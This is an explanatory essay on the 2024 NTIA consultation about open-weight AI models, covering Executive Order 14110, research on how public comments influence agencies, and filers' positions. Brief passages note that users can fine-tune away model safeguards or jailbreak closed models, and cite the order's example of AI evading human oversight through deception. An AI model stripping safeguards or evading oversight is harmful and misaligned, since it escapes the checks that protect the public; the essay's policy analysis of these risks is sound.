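# Who Shaped the United States Policy Record on Open AI Model Weights

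## What the government asked and what it concluded

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public whether the federal government should restrict AI models whose weights anyone can download. It received 332 written comments. In July 2024 NTIA advised President Biden not to restrict these models for the time being, but to watch the technology closely. In *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*, the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien (2024) described NTIA's report as the US government's first on a dispute that had split the industry. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued for keeping the workings of its models closed to guard against misuse, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lobbied for openness on the grounds that it would help innovation.

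NTIA wrote that it had based its findings "in large part" on the comments and on the related meetings it held. It is hard to establish whether that is true and, if so, whose comments influenced the findings.

### Weights, and what follows from releasing them

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts them over a huge number of examples until the model behaves roughly as the developer wants. When NTIA (2024) announced the consultation, it pointed out that someone who already has the weights does not need to train the model from scratch.

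In early 2024 many of the best-known models, including the one behind ChatGPT, were closed. Users sent prompts through a website or an application programming interface (API, a channel through which one program calls on another) and received answers, but they had no access to the weights. Other developers, such as Meta, Google, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, had posted the weights of some of their models for download, though not always of their most advanced ones. A model whose weights can be downloaded is called an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. People often call such models "open source", a phrase that Alan Davidson (2023), who headed NTIA, put in air quotes in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models*. He said that "open source" AI is very different from open source software.

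NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, sets out three consequences of releasing weights.

The first is that anyone can customise the model. Users can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language that the original training data barely covered. They can also shrink it by storing the numbers less precisely or removing some of them, or merge it with other models, and none of this requires new data. All of it typically takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a new model. But the same methods let people strip out the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and then pass the altered copy on. (Users get round the safeguards of closed models too, with cleverly worded "jailbreak" prompts or by fine-tuning through an API. There,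 though, the developer still sits between the user and the model and can screen what goes in. NTIA judged that such defences do not work reliably once the weights are out.)

A developer that releases a model's weights also can no longer withdraw access, moderate use, or see what people do with the model. A distribution site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but anyone who has already downloaded them can share them some other way. The French company Mistral first released the weights of its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent rather than through such a site. BitTorrent is a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution.

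Finally, users can run the model on their own or rented machines. A hospital or bank can then use it without sending records to the developer, but the developer also cannot see what malicious users do with it.

NTIA wrote that release "cannot feasibly be reversed". It acknowledged that size makes some difference, because large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which can be sent legal takedown requests. The main implication for policy is that restrictions on weights are most effective before release, so a government that wants to restrict a model has to decide early, usually with less evidence than it would like.

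### The order and the agency

The consultation began with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The part on open weights applies only to what the order terms a dual-use foundation model. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defines this as an AI model with the following features:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision (the model learns from the raw data itself, without people labelling each example).
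- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, which for present purposes are the weights.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or somebody could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. A model capable of such tasks meets the definition even if its safeguards make it refuse every dangerous request. This is sensible, because someone with the weights can easily remove the refusals.

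In applying the definition, NTIA seems to have relied more on size than on demonstrated danger. It treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as out of scope, and used "foundation model" as a synonym for "dual-use foundation model". It named Mixtral 8x7B as an example, while also writing that no current model, open or closed, gave more help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. NTIA acknowledged that size is a poor guide. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which is below the threshold, outperformed Meta's Llama 2 70B, which is above it, on a number of benchmarks. The models that people were using to generate child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images were also well below the threshold.

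Section 4.6 of the order contains the assignment itself. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to carry it out, acting through the Assistant Secretary who heads NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State. The department had to consult companies, academics, civil society and other stakeholders, on a list of topics that included:

- the risks when people fine-tune open-weight models or remove their safeguards;
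- the benefits to innovation and research, including research into AI safety;
- the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that might manage the risks and maximise the benefits.

The department then had to send the President a report with policy and regulatory recommendations, "based on input from" the consultation. The instruction did not specify how much weight to give any one comment. It also required the department to consult the heads of other relevant agencies, whose views need not appear in any public file.

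NTIA does not usually deal with AI models. It describes itself as the executive-branch agency with principal legal responsibility for advising the President on telecommunications and information policy, and its listed activities include broadband grants, radio spectrum and the internet's domain name system. The section of the U.S. Code that sets out its functions gives it some direct control, chiefly over the frequencies that the federal government's own radio stations use. Most of the other functions are advice, coordination, research and grants. The function closest to AI is studying the convergence of computer and communications technology and making recommendations on it. None of the functions lets NTIA license an AI model or forbid its release. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported when the consultation opened that the agency had no regulatory authority. The White House, Congress or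 another agency would have to carry out anything NTIA recommended.

### The request for comment

Public work on the assignment began on 13 December 2023, when NTIA (2023) launched its review at an event that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, hosted in Washington. Davidson's remarks there predate every comment in the file. He repeated a venture capitalist's line that "You don't open source the Manhattan Project", and called it perhaps extreme, but granted that there were clear concerns about releasing the most advanced models without safeguards. He weighed those concerns against the worry that a handful of companies might end up controlling the most important models. He then said that the debate did not have to be "either-or", and that policy could promote both safety and broad access. The advice of the following July is consistent with that position.

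NTIA announced its request for comment on 21 February 2024. A request for comment is a public call for views that proposes no rule and binds no one. The Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, published the request on 26 February, and comments were due 30 days later, by 27 March. Comments went into docket NTIA-2023-0009, the public file of the proceeding.

The 270-day deadline fell on 26 July. That day the White House listed the report among the tasks that agencies had completed on schedule and said it would be released soon (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). NTIA published it on 30 July. It had gone to the White House the week before, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). NTIA had about four months after the comment deadline to read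 the submissions, consult the rest of the government and write about fifty pages.

The request contains nine numbered questions and 39 lettered sub-questions, and NTIA told commenters that they need not answer them all. They fall into these groups:

- **What "open" means (questions 1 and 4).** NTIA asked how to define "widely available", and whether to set a number, such as 10,000 or a million recipients. It asked how long it takes for an open model to match a closed one, and whether publishing other components alongside the weights changes the picture.
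- **Risks and benefits (2 and 3).** These cover security, privacy, equity, competition, research, human rights and the national interest.
- **Technical matters (5).** NTIA wanted to know which tests can reveal the risks of a release, whether effective safeguards exist, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already out, at what cost and how reliably.
- **Law and business (6).** Here the agency asked what the history of open-source software can teach, and how licence terms affect competition and risk.
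- **Governance (7).** This is the longest question, with ten parts. Among them are what role the US government should take in "supporting or restricting" the availability of weights, whether hosting sites should carry models that fail safety standards, and whether particular people or entities should not have access.
- **Planning under change (8).** One part asks whether the computing power that went into a model is a useful long-term measure of risk. The order used a cutoff of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
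- **Anything else (9).**

Two ideas in the report were already largely present in NTIA's questions, so their appearance in the report does not show that a commenter put them there. In Question 2, NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, and a sub-question extended the comparison to other software and sources of information. That comparison contains most of the idea of marginal risk (the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing technology pose), which became the report's main test. NTIA also asked how long open models take to catch up, which anticipated something it later advised the government to track.

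The background text of the request also leans slightly toward openness, with three paragraphs on the benefits of open models and one on the risks. This is weak evidence that NTIA had a settled view, since the risk paragraph is serious and the questions are fairly even. Still, commenters who favoured openness did not need to convince NTIA that it had merits.

### The verdict

NTIA considered three courses: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the technology while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence so far was too thin to show that the government should restrict these models now, or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks and benefits, evaluate it against thresholds, and be ready to act on the results, possibly by restricting access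 to models. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the weights of "currently available systems".

Officials presented this as a decision for openness. NTIA (2024) headed its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", and in it Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "embracing openness". Nextgov went further, reporting that NTIA had found that the weights of foundation models should be publicly available, a stronger claim than any in the verdict. Davidson told O'Brien that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier, and that the report took a "more balanced view". This suggests that opinion had shifted, though he did not say why.

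The finding about evidence is even-handed, but in practice it favours release, because if the government does nothing, developers go on releasing weights that nobody can recall. NTIA argued that a ban would cut off the evidence the government needed and keep researchers, regulators and companies from learning about the technology. It also conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had built or released the dangerous model. Monitoring was supposed to give early warning. But NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks, so the advice to wait depended on the government building that capacity. NTIA also did not examine in detail what legal authority the government had to impose restrictions.

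## What research finds about the influence of public comments

Researchers have studied for about thirty years whether public comments change what US agencies do. Nearly all of this work concerns notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule. NTIA's consultation ended in advice rather than a rule, and NTIA did not ask the public to comment on a draft of that advice. Findings about who tends to win therefore need caution when applied to this consultation, and the main research method cannot be used on it.

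### How researchers measure influence

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the steps of a rulemaking. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, notes that the law lets anyone participate but gives nobody a right to influence the result. An agency may read every comment and change nothing. It does have to respond, though. For decades courts treated this obligation as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, and about ten years ago, as Levin (2025) recounts in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, the Supreme Court recast it as a procedural duty under the Act itself. An agency that passes over a serious objection risks losing the rule in court. (This pressure depends on the agency using the procedure in the first place. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe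 how the administration has curtailed public participation over the past year.)

A rulemaking produces a proposal, a set of comments, and a final rule with the agency's answers. To measure influence, researchers record what a commenter wanted, such as a later deadline or a looser emissions limit, and check whether the text moved in that direction between the proposal and the final rule. The proposal serves as a baseline because it shows roughly what the agency would have done if nobody had commented. Some newer studies use software to measure how much wording a comment shares with the final rule. Commenters often quote the proposal, so this measure can mislead unless the researcher allows for wording that was already there.

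Even a published proposal is an imperfect baseline. Stuart Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* raises the possibility that agencies "over-propose", asking for more than they want so that they can look responsive when they back down. In a 2019 Niskanen Center podcast, *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter said that agencies write longer and less readable proposals when interest groups are watching closely and courts are likely to get involved. If a proposal is partly a bargaining position, a retreat from it can look like a concession to commenters even if the agency always expected to end up there.

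### Whose comments change rules

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports in its literature review that early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. Two articles from 2006 changed this view. One of them, *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (Yackee, 2006, *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*), analysed 1,444 interest-group comments on forty rules. It concluded that groups that state their preferences during the comment period can often move the rule towards what they want.

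The other article, *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006, *Journal of Politics*), examined which groups influenced final rules. It covered over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Yackee and Yackee found that business commenters had important influence over final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence also grew with the share of comments that came from business.

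Both samples are small compared with the 3,410 notice-and-comment rules that federal agencies issued in 2015 alone, a count Yackee cites in her 2019 review. A study that looks for changes after the comment period will also miss any influence a company had while the agency was drafting its proposal.

Later work disagrees about the influence of business. Maraam Dwidar, then at the University of Texas, told the Niskanen Center about her study of lobbying coalitions. For about 350 rules from about 90 agencies, dating from 2005 to 2015, she measured how similar each final rule was to the comments that coalitions had signed together. Coalitions of different kinds of organisation had significantly more influence. She gave the example of a business such as Sony working with an advocacy group such as the American Civil Liberties Union. She found no such advantage for coalitions that crossed party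 lines, included business interests or had more resources.

Dwidar and Thomas, in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, applied a similar measure to lobbyists who used to be government officials. They used plagiarism-detection software to compare about 2,000 comments from 2000 to 2016 with the corresponding final rules. They had expected groups with such lobbyists to do better, but found no evidence that they did. However, this method only detects wording that passed from a comment into a rule. A former official may be useful mainly for knowing whom to call, which this method would not detect. They also point to recent research that found substantial inequalities in influence between richer and poorer groups, so it is still unclear who benefits most.

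Researchers agree more about which requests succeed. Shapiro looked at 12 rules from seven agencies, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million, and identified 708 issues that commenters had raised. The agencies made changes on 42 percent of them. They agreed to 54 percent of requests for clarification and 38 percent of requests for substantive changes. Economic objections succeeded 29 percent of the time and legal objections only 14 percent, even though legal objections drew the longest replies.

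In Shapiro's sample, it made no difference whether one commenter or several had raised an issue. Other research mostly agrees, though Tran and colleagues credit Yackee and her co-authors with showing that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content. Mass campaigns in particular seem to achieve little. *Public Pressure*, a study of why agencies sometimes get so much mail, shows that most public comments come from organised campaigns and resemble petition signatures more than independent submissions. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, summarise earlier findings that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests send very long ones that seem intended for "packing the record" before a lawsuit.

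The content and quality of comments appear to matter more. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission between 2010 and 2022, and how the final rules cited them. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members than to others, but it did respond more to better comments. Tran and colleagues report a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in which respondents similarly said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

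NTIA received 332 comments, which is unusually many but still manageable. A speaker at the *Forum on Enhancing Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, held by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, said that the median proposed rule gets about 12 comments and that the most common number is zero. The Federal Communications Commission's 2017 rulemaking on net neutrality drew over 20 million, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. NTIA's staff could plausibly have read every comment, so a well-argued one from an unknown person had at least a chance of influencing them.

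### How often agencies would have changed the text anyway

Two studies from 2026 use far more material than the earlier ones, and at first sight they disagree. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies, including NTIA, over the years 2016 to 2026. They used language models to split the rules into provisions and the comments into individual claims, and then to match the two. Among comments matched to provisions that an agency had modified, 10.8 percent had their wording taken directly into the rule, and in another 11.8 percent of cases the agency engaged with the substance in its own words. For provisions that the agency had newly added, the figures were 26 and 32 percent. Spangher and colleagues conclude that agencies are broadly responsive. (When people checked 70 of the labels for direct uptake, they confirmed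 80 percent of them.)

Fan and Yao (2026) are much more cautious in *Who Gets Heeded?*. They matched 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings to specific obligations in the proposed rules, such as a threshold, a deadline or a reporting duty. They could verify 12,243 obligations, from 29 of the rulemakings. The EPA revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5 percent of the rest. The gap was smaller and statistically inconclusive when they compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The EPA revised obligations with at least one opposing commenter about as often as those with at least one supporter. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

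The two results are compatible because the studies start from different text. Spangher and colleagues start from text that the agency changed or added and ask how many of the matching comments resemble it. Fan and Yao start from everything the agency proposed, so they can also measure how often it revised text that drew little or no comment. This is their second figure, 51.5 percent. The figures come from one agency, and Fan and Yao deliberately included rulemakings that attracted a lot of attention. They also call their findings descriptive, because comments may cluster on provisions that the agency was going to revise anyway.

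An agency's citation of a comment also does not prove that the comment influenced the rule. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which Tran and colleagues summarise, covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change in response about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

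### Influence before and after the comment period

Some of the most important contacts may happen when no comment period is open. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) traced interest groups' participation in EPA's rules on industrial emissions of toxic air pollutants, from the drafting of the proposal through the comment period to what happened after EPA had issued the rule. They coded the docket indexes and the preambles to the final rules. They argue that participation is lopsided at critical but obscure stages, and that the imbalance affects the substance of the rules. They are more confident about participation than about influence, which they traced "to a lesser extent". Technical air-pollution rules may also be an extreme case, since few groups other than the regulated companies have the money and expertise to follow them.

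Of these studies, Yackee (2012), *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, comes closest to NTIA's situation. Yackee examined 19 rules from seven transportation-related agencies, all of which began with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. An agency publishes this notice, which contains a preamble and a set of questions, before it has proposed anything, much as NTIA published its request for comment. She drew on government documents, interviews with 15 officials and a telephone survey, and tracked 133 interested parties. She found that private conversations between these parties and officials sometimes influenced the content of the proposals, even after she controlled for more public forms of participation. She also found suggestive evidence that lobbying helped stop some rules from going ahead.

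Yackee attributes this to the give and take of conversation. An official can raise a doubt, and the lobbyist can respond with an answer or more data while the text can still be changed. A written comment doesn't allow that exchange, but she cites a 2009 study by Naughton and colleagues which found that formal comments submitted before a proposal can also influence what an agency decides. Both findings suggest that an agency is most open to persuasion before it has committed itself in public. If so, NTIA's commenters and anyone who spoke privately to its officials reached the agency at a good time.

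Outsiders can also lobby after an agency has finished its draft, while the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews significant rules before they are issued. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) compares the drafts that agencies sent to the White House, an unusually good baseline, with the final published text. It covers more than 1,500 rules reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011, and uses software that ignored punctuation and reordering. Rules changed more when groups had lobbied. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Later work by Haeder and Yackee, summarised in Yackee's review, found that the text of the lobbied rules changed by 18 percent on average at this stage.

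The 18 percent figure measures how much the text changed, not whether it changed the way the lobbyists wanted. Still, it means a final document can differ noticeably from the draft written by the people who read the comments. NTIA's report also went through the White House before publication.

### Studies of AI dockets

Tran and colleagues conducted the broadest study to date of comments on federal AI policy. They searched for AI dockets, using "Open Model Weights" as one of their search terms, and kept 40 that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They excluded duplicates and submissions shorter than two pages, then counted the evidence cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments. Among comments of equal length, those from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities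 cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the theory that companies dominate AI policy through comments alone, by overwhelming officials with more technical information than anyone else can supply. They add that companies have large advantages over other groups in lobbying, in the media and in testimony to Congress. Their cut-off removed 10,452 submissions, most of them from individuals, so the study provides little evidence about short comments from the public. The study measures the information commenters supplied but not whether officials used it. Many of the dockets never led to a regulation, so "an outcome variable for us to test influence is not available".

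In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared NTIA's consultation with consultations on AI in Australia and Colombia. They examined how each government publicised its call for comments, who responded, what background material people received, and whether the government showed that it had used the replies. They concluded that policymakers in all three countries did not appear responsive to the comments.

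This is a reasonable criticism of how governments explain themselves, but it is weaker as a finding about influence, because an agency can use a comment without telling the person who wrote it. Aaronson and Moreno also report that anonymous commenters on NTIA's docket strongly advocated open-source AI. NTIA then advised against restricting open-weight models, so these commenters got much of what they wanted, whether or not their comments influenced the agency. Tran and colleagues quote with approval the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's general point that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself show that the group captured the agency.

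Machine-written comments make agreement between a comment and a final report an even worse guide to influence. Spangher and colleagues asked language models how proposed rules should change, and compared the answers with what people had submitted. Only 18 to 30 percent of the machine-written feedback aligned with real comments. The models criticised proposals broadly, with few of the specifics, citations and personal experiences that people bring. Most of the models agreed most often with commenters from government and industry, and least often with labour unions. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports a rapidly growing share of machine-written text in English and Swedish parliamentary motions, none of which disclosed its use. ChatGPT was widely available when NTIA took comments, so some filers may well have used it. A general comment that lists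 benefits and risks will agree with almost any balanced report.

### Why the usual method fails here

NTIA published questions and then a report, with no draft recommendations in between, so nobody outside the government can compare versions from before and after the comments to see what changed. If an argument appears in both the report and a comment, NTIA might have learned it from that comment, another comment, a published paper that the commenter had also read, or its own staff in 2023.

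NTIA's report also lacks the responses to comments that accompany a final rule. Agencies must respond to significant comments in a rulemaking but not in a request for comment, so NTIA could ignore any argument without giving a reason. Agencies rarely leave a serious objection unanswered in a rulemaking because doing so is a legal risk. In NTIA's report, the omission of a comment is very weak evidence of what officials thought, since they could have rejected it, agreed but had no room for it, or never thought about it.

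A report on AI policy can document how feedback changed it. The working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) put a draft online in March 2025, received over 60 responses, and then published a summary of the feedback and an explanation of how it had incorporated it. Readers can compare the draft with the final version to see what changed. The summary doesn't name the respondents, however, which makes it harder to trace changes to particular people or organisations.

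For NTIA, the nearest thing to a baseline is the public record from before the comments arrived: the executive order, Davidson's remarks of December 2023, and the request for comment itself. This record is a poor substitute for a draft, because officials often hold views they do not publish and the request for comment asked questions rather than taking positions. If an idea was already in the record in February 2024, it is safe to say that the comments did not introduce it. An idea's absence from the record is much weaker evidence that the comments did introduce it.

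### Four tests to use instead

Without a proper baseline, one can still ask four questions about any view that appears in both the report and a comment.

*Did the filer ask for it?* The comment itself must contain a specific request, argument or piece of evidence. Material the organisation published after July 2024 does not count, and general agreement is not enough. For example, a filer who wrote that the government should balance innovation and safety did not ask for anything that NTIA could have refused.

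If NTIA had already made a point before a comment repeated it, the comment may have given the agency more confidence or a better example, but it did not supply the idea. This applies to much of the reasoning about marginal risk, which was already in NTIA's questions.

When every filer asks for the same thing and the report adopts it, the match does not show whose comment mattered. When filers disagree and the report takes a side, that side's comments may have influenced it. But disputed requests may not be the most influential ones. Haeder and Yackee argue that the White House finds it easier to act when lobbyists agree, because it can then please one group without angering another. If NTIA was similar, comments had the most effect when filers agreed, which is also when it is hardest to credit any one comment.

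If the report cites a comment, somebody at NTIA knew of it and thought it worth mentioning. Love's results are a reason not to infer more than that, although his explanation does not fully apply here, because NTIA had no rule to defend in court and so had less reason to cite comments it meant to ignore. It may still have had other reasons, such as showing that it had listened to all sides. An unusual phrase, figure or chain of reasoning that appears in both the comment and the report is better evidence of influence than a citation, unless the filer took it from a source NTIA could also have read.

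How much should a match change anyone's mind? A likelihood ratio gives the answer. It is the probability of seeing the match if the comment persuaded the agency, divided by the probability of seeing it if the comment did not. Suppose that NTIA already leaned towards a view and would have adopted it with probability 0.8 in any case, and that a persuasive comment would have made adoption certain. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones. Then:

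P(match if persuaded) ÷ P(match if not persuaded) = 1.0 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

The match is only 1.25 times as likely with influence as without it. Someone who started at a 50 percent probability of influence should therefore move to about 56 percent. If NTIA had instead had only a 0.1 probability of adopting the view on its own, the match would be 10 times as likely with influence, and the same person should move to about 91 percent. So a match is strong evidence of influence only when the agency would probably not have adopted the view otherwise. On a docket where the agency leaned towards openness from the start, supporters of openness may have got most of what they asked for but have the least evidence that their comments made a difference.

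A comment can also persuade an agency without changing the outcome. In the first set of numbers, the comment raises the chance of adoption from 80% to 100%. Even if it did persuade NTIA, there was an 80% chance that the report would have taken the same view without it.

It is usually easier to show that a filer failed to persuade NTIA than that a filer succeeded. If persuasion always led to adoption, a report that did not adopt a filer's request would show that the filer had not persuaded NTIA. In practice, this inference is less certain because someone more senior can overrule an official whom a comment has convinced.

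The four tests affect different parts of the ratio. If NTIA had expressed a view before the comments, it was more likely to have adopted that view anyway, so a match with a comment is weaker evidence of influence. An unusual phrase makes the evidence stronger because it is less likely to match by coincidence. The results cannot simply be multiplied together, because they are not independent. A report that cites a comment is also likely to repeat some of its wording, so counting the citation and the wording as separate signs would overstate the evidence.

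The EPA figures suggest that weak ratios also occur in real data, not only with conveniently chosen numbers. Fan and Yao found that the agency revised 69.0 percent of heavily commented obligations and 51.5 percent of the others, a ratio of about 1.34. This ratio doesn't measure persuasion, but it means that someone who knew only that the EPA had revised an obligation could infer very little about whether it had drawn many comments.

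## Who filed, and whose comments the report cites

On 5 April 2024, nine days after the deadline, NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362. Neither source explains the difference, which could be due to late submissions or, since only one digit differs, a typing error. NTIA still used 332 in its July report, so that is the safer figure.

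The number of comments also differs from the number of organisations that took part. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for American Progress and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights jointly filed one comment. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, signed two comments.

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of the whole docket by who sent each comment and what they wanted, so there are no reliable percentages for, say, the share of filers who opposed restrictions. Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type, but only for their 40 dockets combined. *Talking to a Brick Wall* is a "landscape analysis" of the dialogue between NTIA and the public.

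One commentator summed up their impression of the comments in the title *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*. The commentator, who quotes the language model Claude 3 Opus on the comments, also complained that many supporters of openness called for "appropriate safeguards" to avoid the trade-offs. The complaint is fair, because users can strip the safeguards from open weights. A filer who asked for both openness and safeguards left NTIA to decide which to put first.

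Individual positions are easier to establish, because some filers posted their comments on their own websites, NTIA quoted dozens of comments in its endnotes, and OSI summarised 31. OSI's list needs some care, because OSI campaigns for open-source AI and picked comments it found "compelling". For example, it left out OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

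### What the companies asked for

OpenAI told NTIA, in a passage the report quotes, that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had had the weights, OpenAI wrote, they could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the developer. This is an argument for keeping some weights closed, but OpenAI does not ask for a ban in the quoted passages. It wrote that developers need to become more sophisticated in deciding whether and how to release a model, and it called the future presence of catastrophic risks "inherently uncertain".

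Google and Microsoft had each released the weights of some models and kept others closed, and their requests fall somewhere in the middle. Google wanted a rigorous assessment of benefits and risks. It called the benefits of open models "profound" and warned that people could use the models to speed up deepfakes, disinformation and malicious services. Microsoft asked for assessments of the specific features of available weights that create risk. According to the Open Source Initiative, Microsoft also wanted the government to talk directly to open-source communities before intervening.

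Among the companies that build or host open-weight models, Databricks opposed restrictions most strongly. It told NTIA that open weights "should be allowed, even at the frontier level", and that regulation should fall on whoever deploys a highly capable model in a consumer product or a high-risk setting. EleutherAI, a non-profit institute that trains open models, said restrictions would be costly and bring comparatively little benefit. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, wrote that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions.

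Others emphasized standards more. Meta wanted common standards for risk assessments and benchmarks, and argued that the broad availability of American open models served the national interest. Hugging Face asked for best-practice standards and for safety by design, when developers build a model and when others deploy it. Stability AI, known for its image generators, wanted regulation that left room for both large developers of closed models and people who adapt and share open ones. IBM asked the government to preserve open innovation, and the chipmaker Intel wanted security protocols for finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

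These positions are unsurprising, since each company more or less described the policy under which its own business would do well. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the same point about its opponents, warning NTIA to be wary of general claims about the dangers of open models, especially from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. A16z invests in AI companies, so a reader could apply the warning to its own comment too.

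Trade associations tended to make milder requests. In its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents roughly 375 companies, asked for a risk-based approach that took account of how open a model was and in what way. The Information Technology Industry Council and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) also asked for policy based on risk. So many associations probably settled on this uncontroversial phrase because they speak for members with different business models. BSA, which represents software companies, was more specific and asked NTIA to avoid restricting open foundation models.

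The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged NTIA to rely on "sound science" rather than unsubstantiated concerns that open models put society at greater risk. It also complained that a "denial" would deprive the agency of robust feedback and risk leading it to ignore data. The denial was probably NTIA's refusal to extend the 30-day comment period. If so, the short deadline may have affected who filed, because an organisation with policy staff can write a long comment in a month more easily than a volunteer project can.

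### What everyone else asked for

The non-profit groups were less united than the companies. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which had hosted NTIA's launch event, filed a comment at least forty pages long. It asked NTIA to compare open models with closed models, with existing technology such as the internet, and with smaller models that carry similar risks and would be much harder to control. The last several pages NTIA cites discuss whether restrictions on publishing weights would violate the First Amendment right to free speech.

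Several groups were mainly worried about concentrated power. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, responded to five of NTIA's nine questions. According to OSI's summary, it wanted federal agencies to coordinate so that a healthy supply of open models would offset the dominance of a few companies with closed models. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, wanted public computing resources alongside open weights so that new developers could train models. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked regulators to encourage beneficial uses of open technology rather than depend on closed systems to reduce risk.

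The ACLU and its partners were more sceptical, warning that large developers may benefit from openness for a while, then withdraw it once smaller rivals depend on them. They also pointed out that nothing requires the big cloud companies to host open models. Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted NTIA to look at how AI was consolidating corporate power, but it also wrote that malicious users can strip safety features from open models. Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse, told NTIA that people were already using open models to make abuse images and to extort children.

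Some free-market groups also filed comments. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, argued that publishing weights communicates information to a computer, much as publishing software does, and that people who want to publish them have a protected free speech interest. Stout (2024), of the International Center for Law & Economics, asked for regulation grounded in empirical evidence. According to OSI's summary, he wanted solid evidence to be required before any intervention.

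Groups concerned with the safety of advanced AI asked for controls short of a general ban. The Transformative Futures Institute favoured structured access, in which users reach a model through an API while the developer keeps the weights and can block misuse. The Future Society wanted the government to define categories such as "high-risk" and "unacceptable-risk", with thresholds and required safeguards for each, though it worried that overly strict rules would concentrate the market. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society, wanted safeguards for all foundation models, open and closed, in proportion to their risk.

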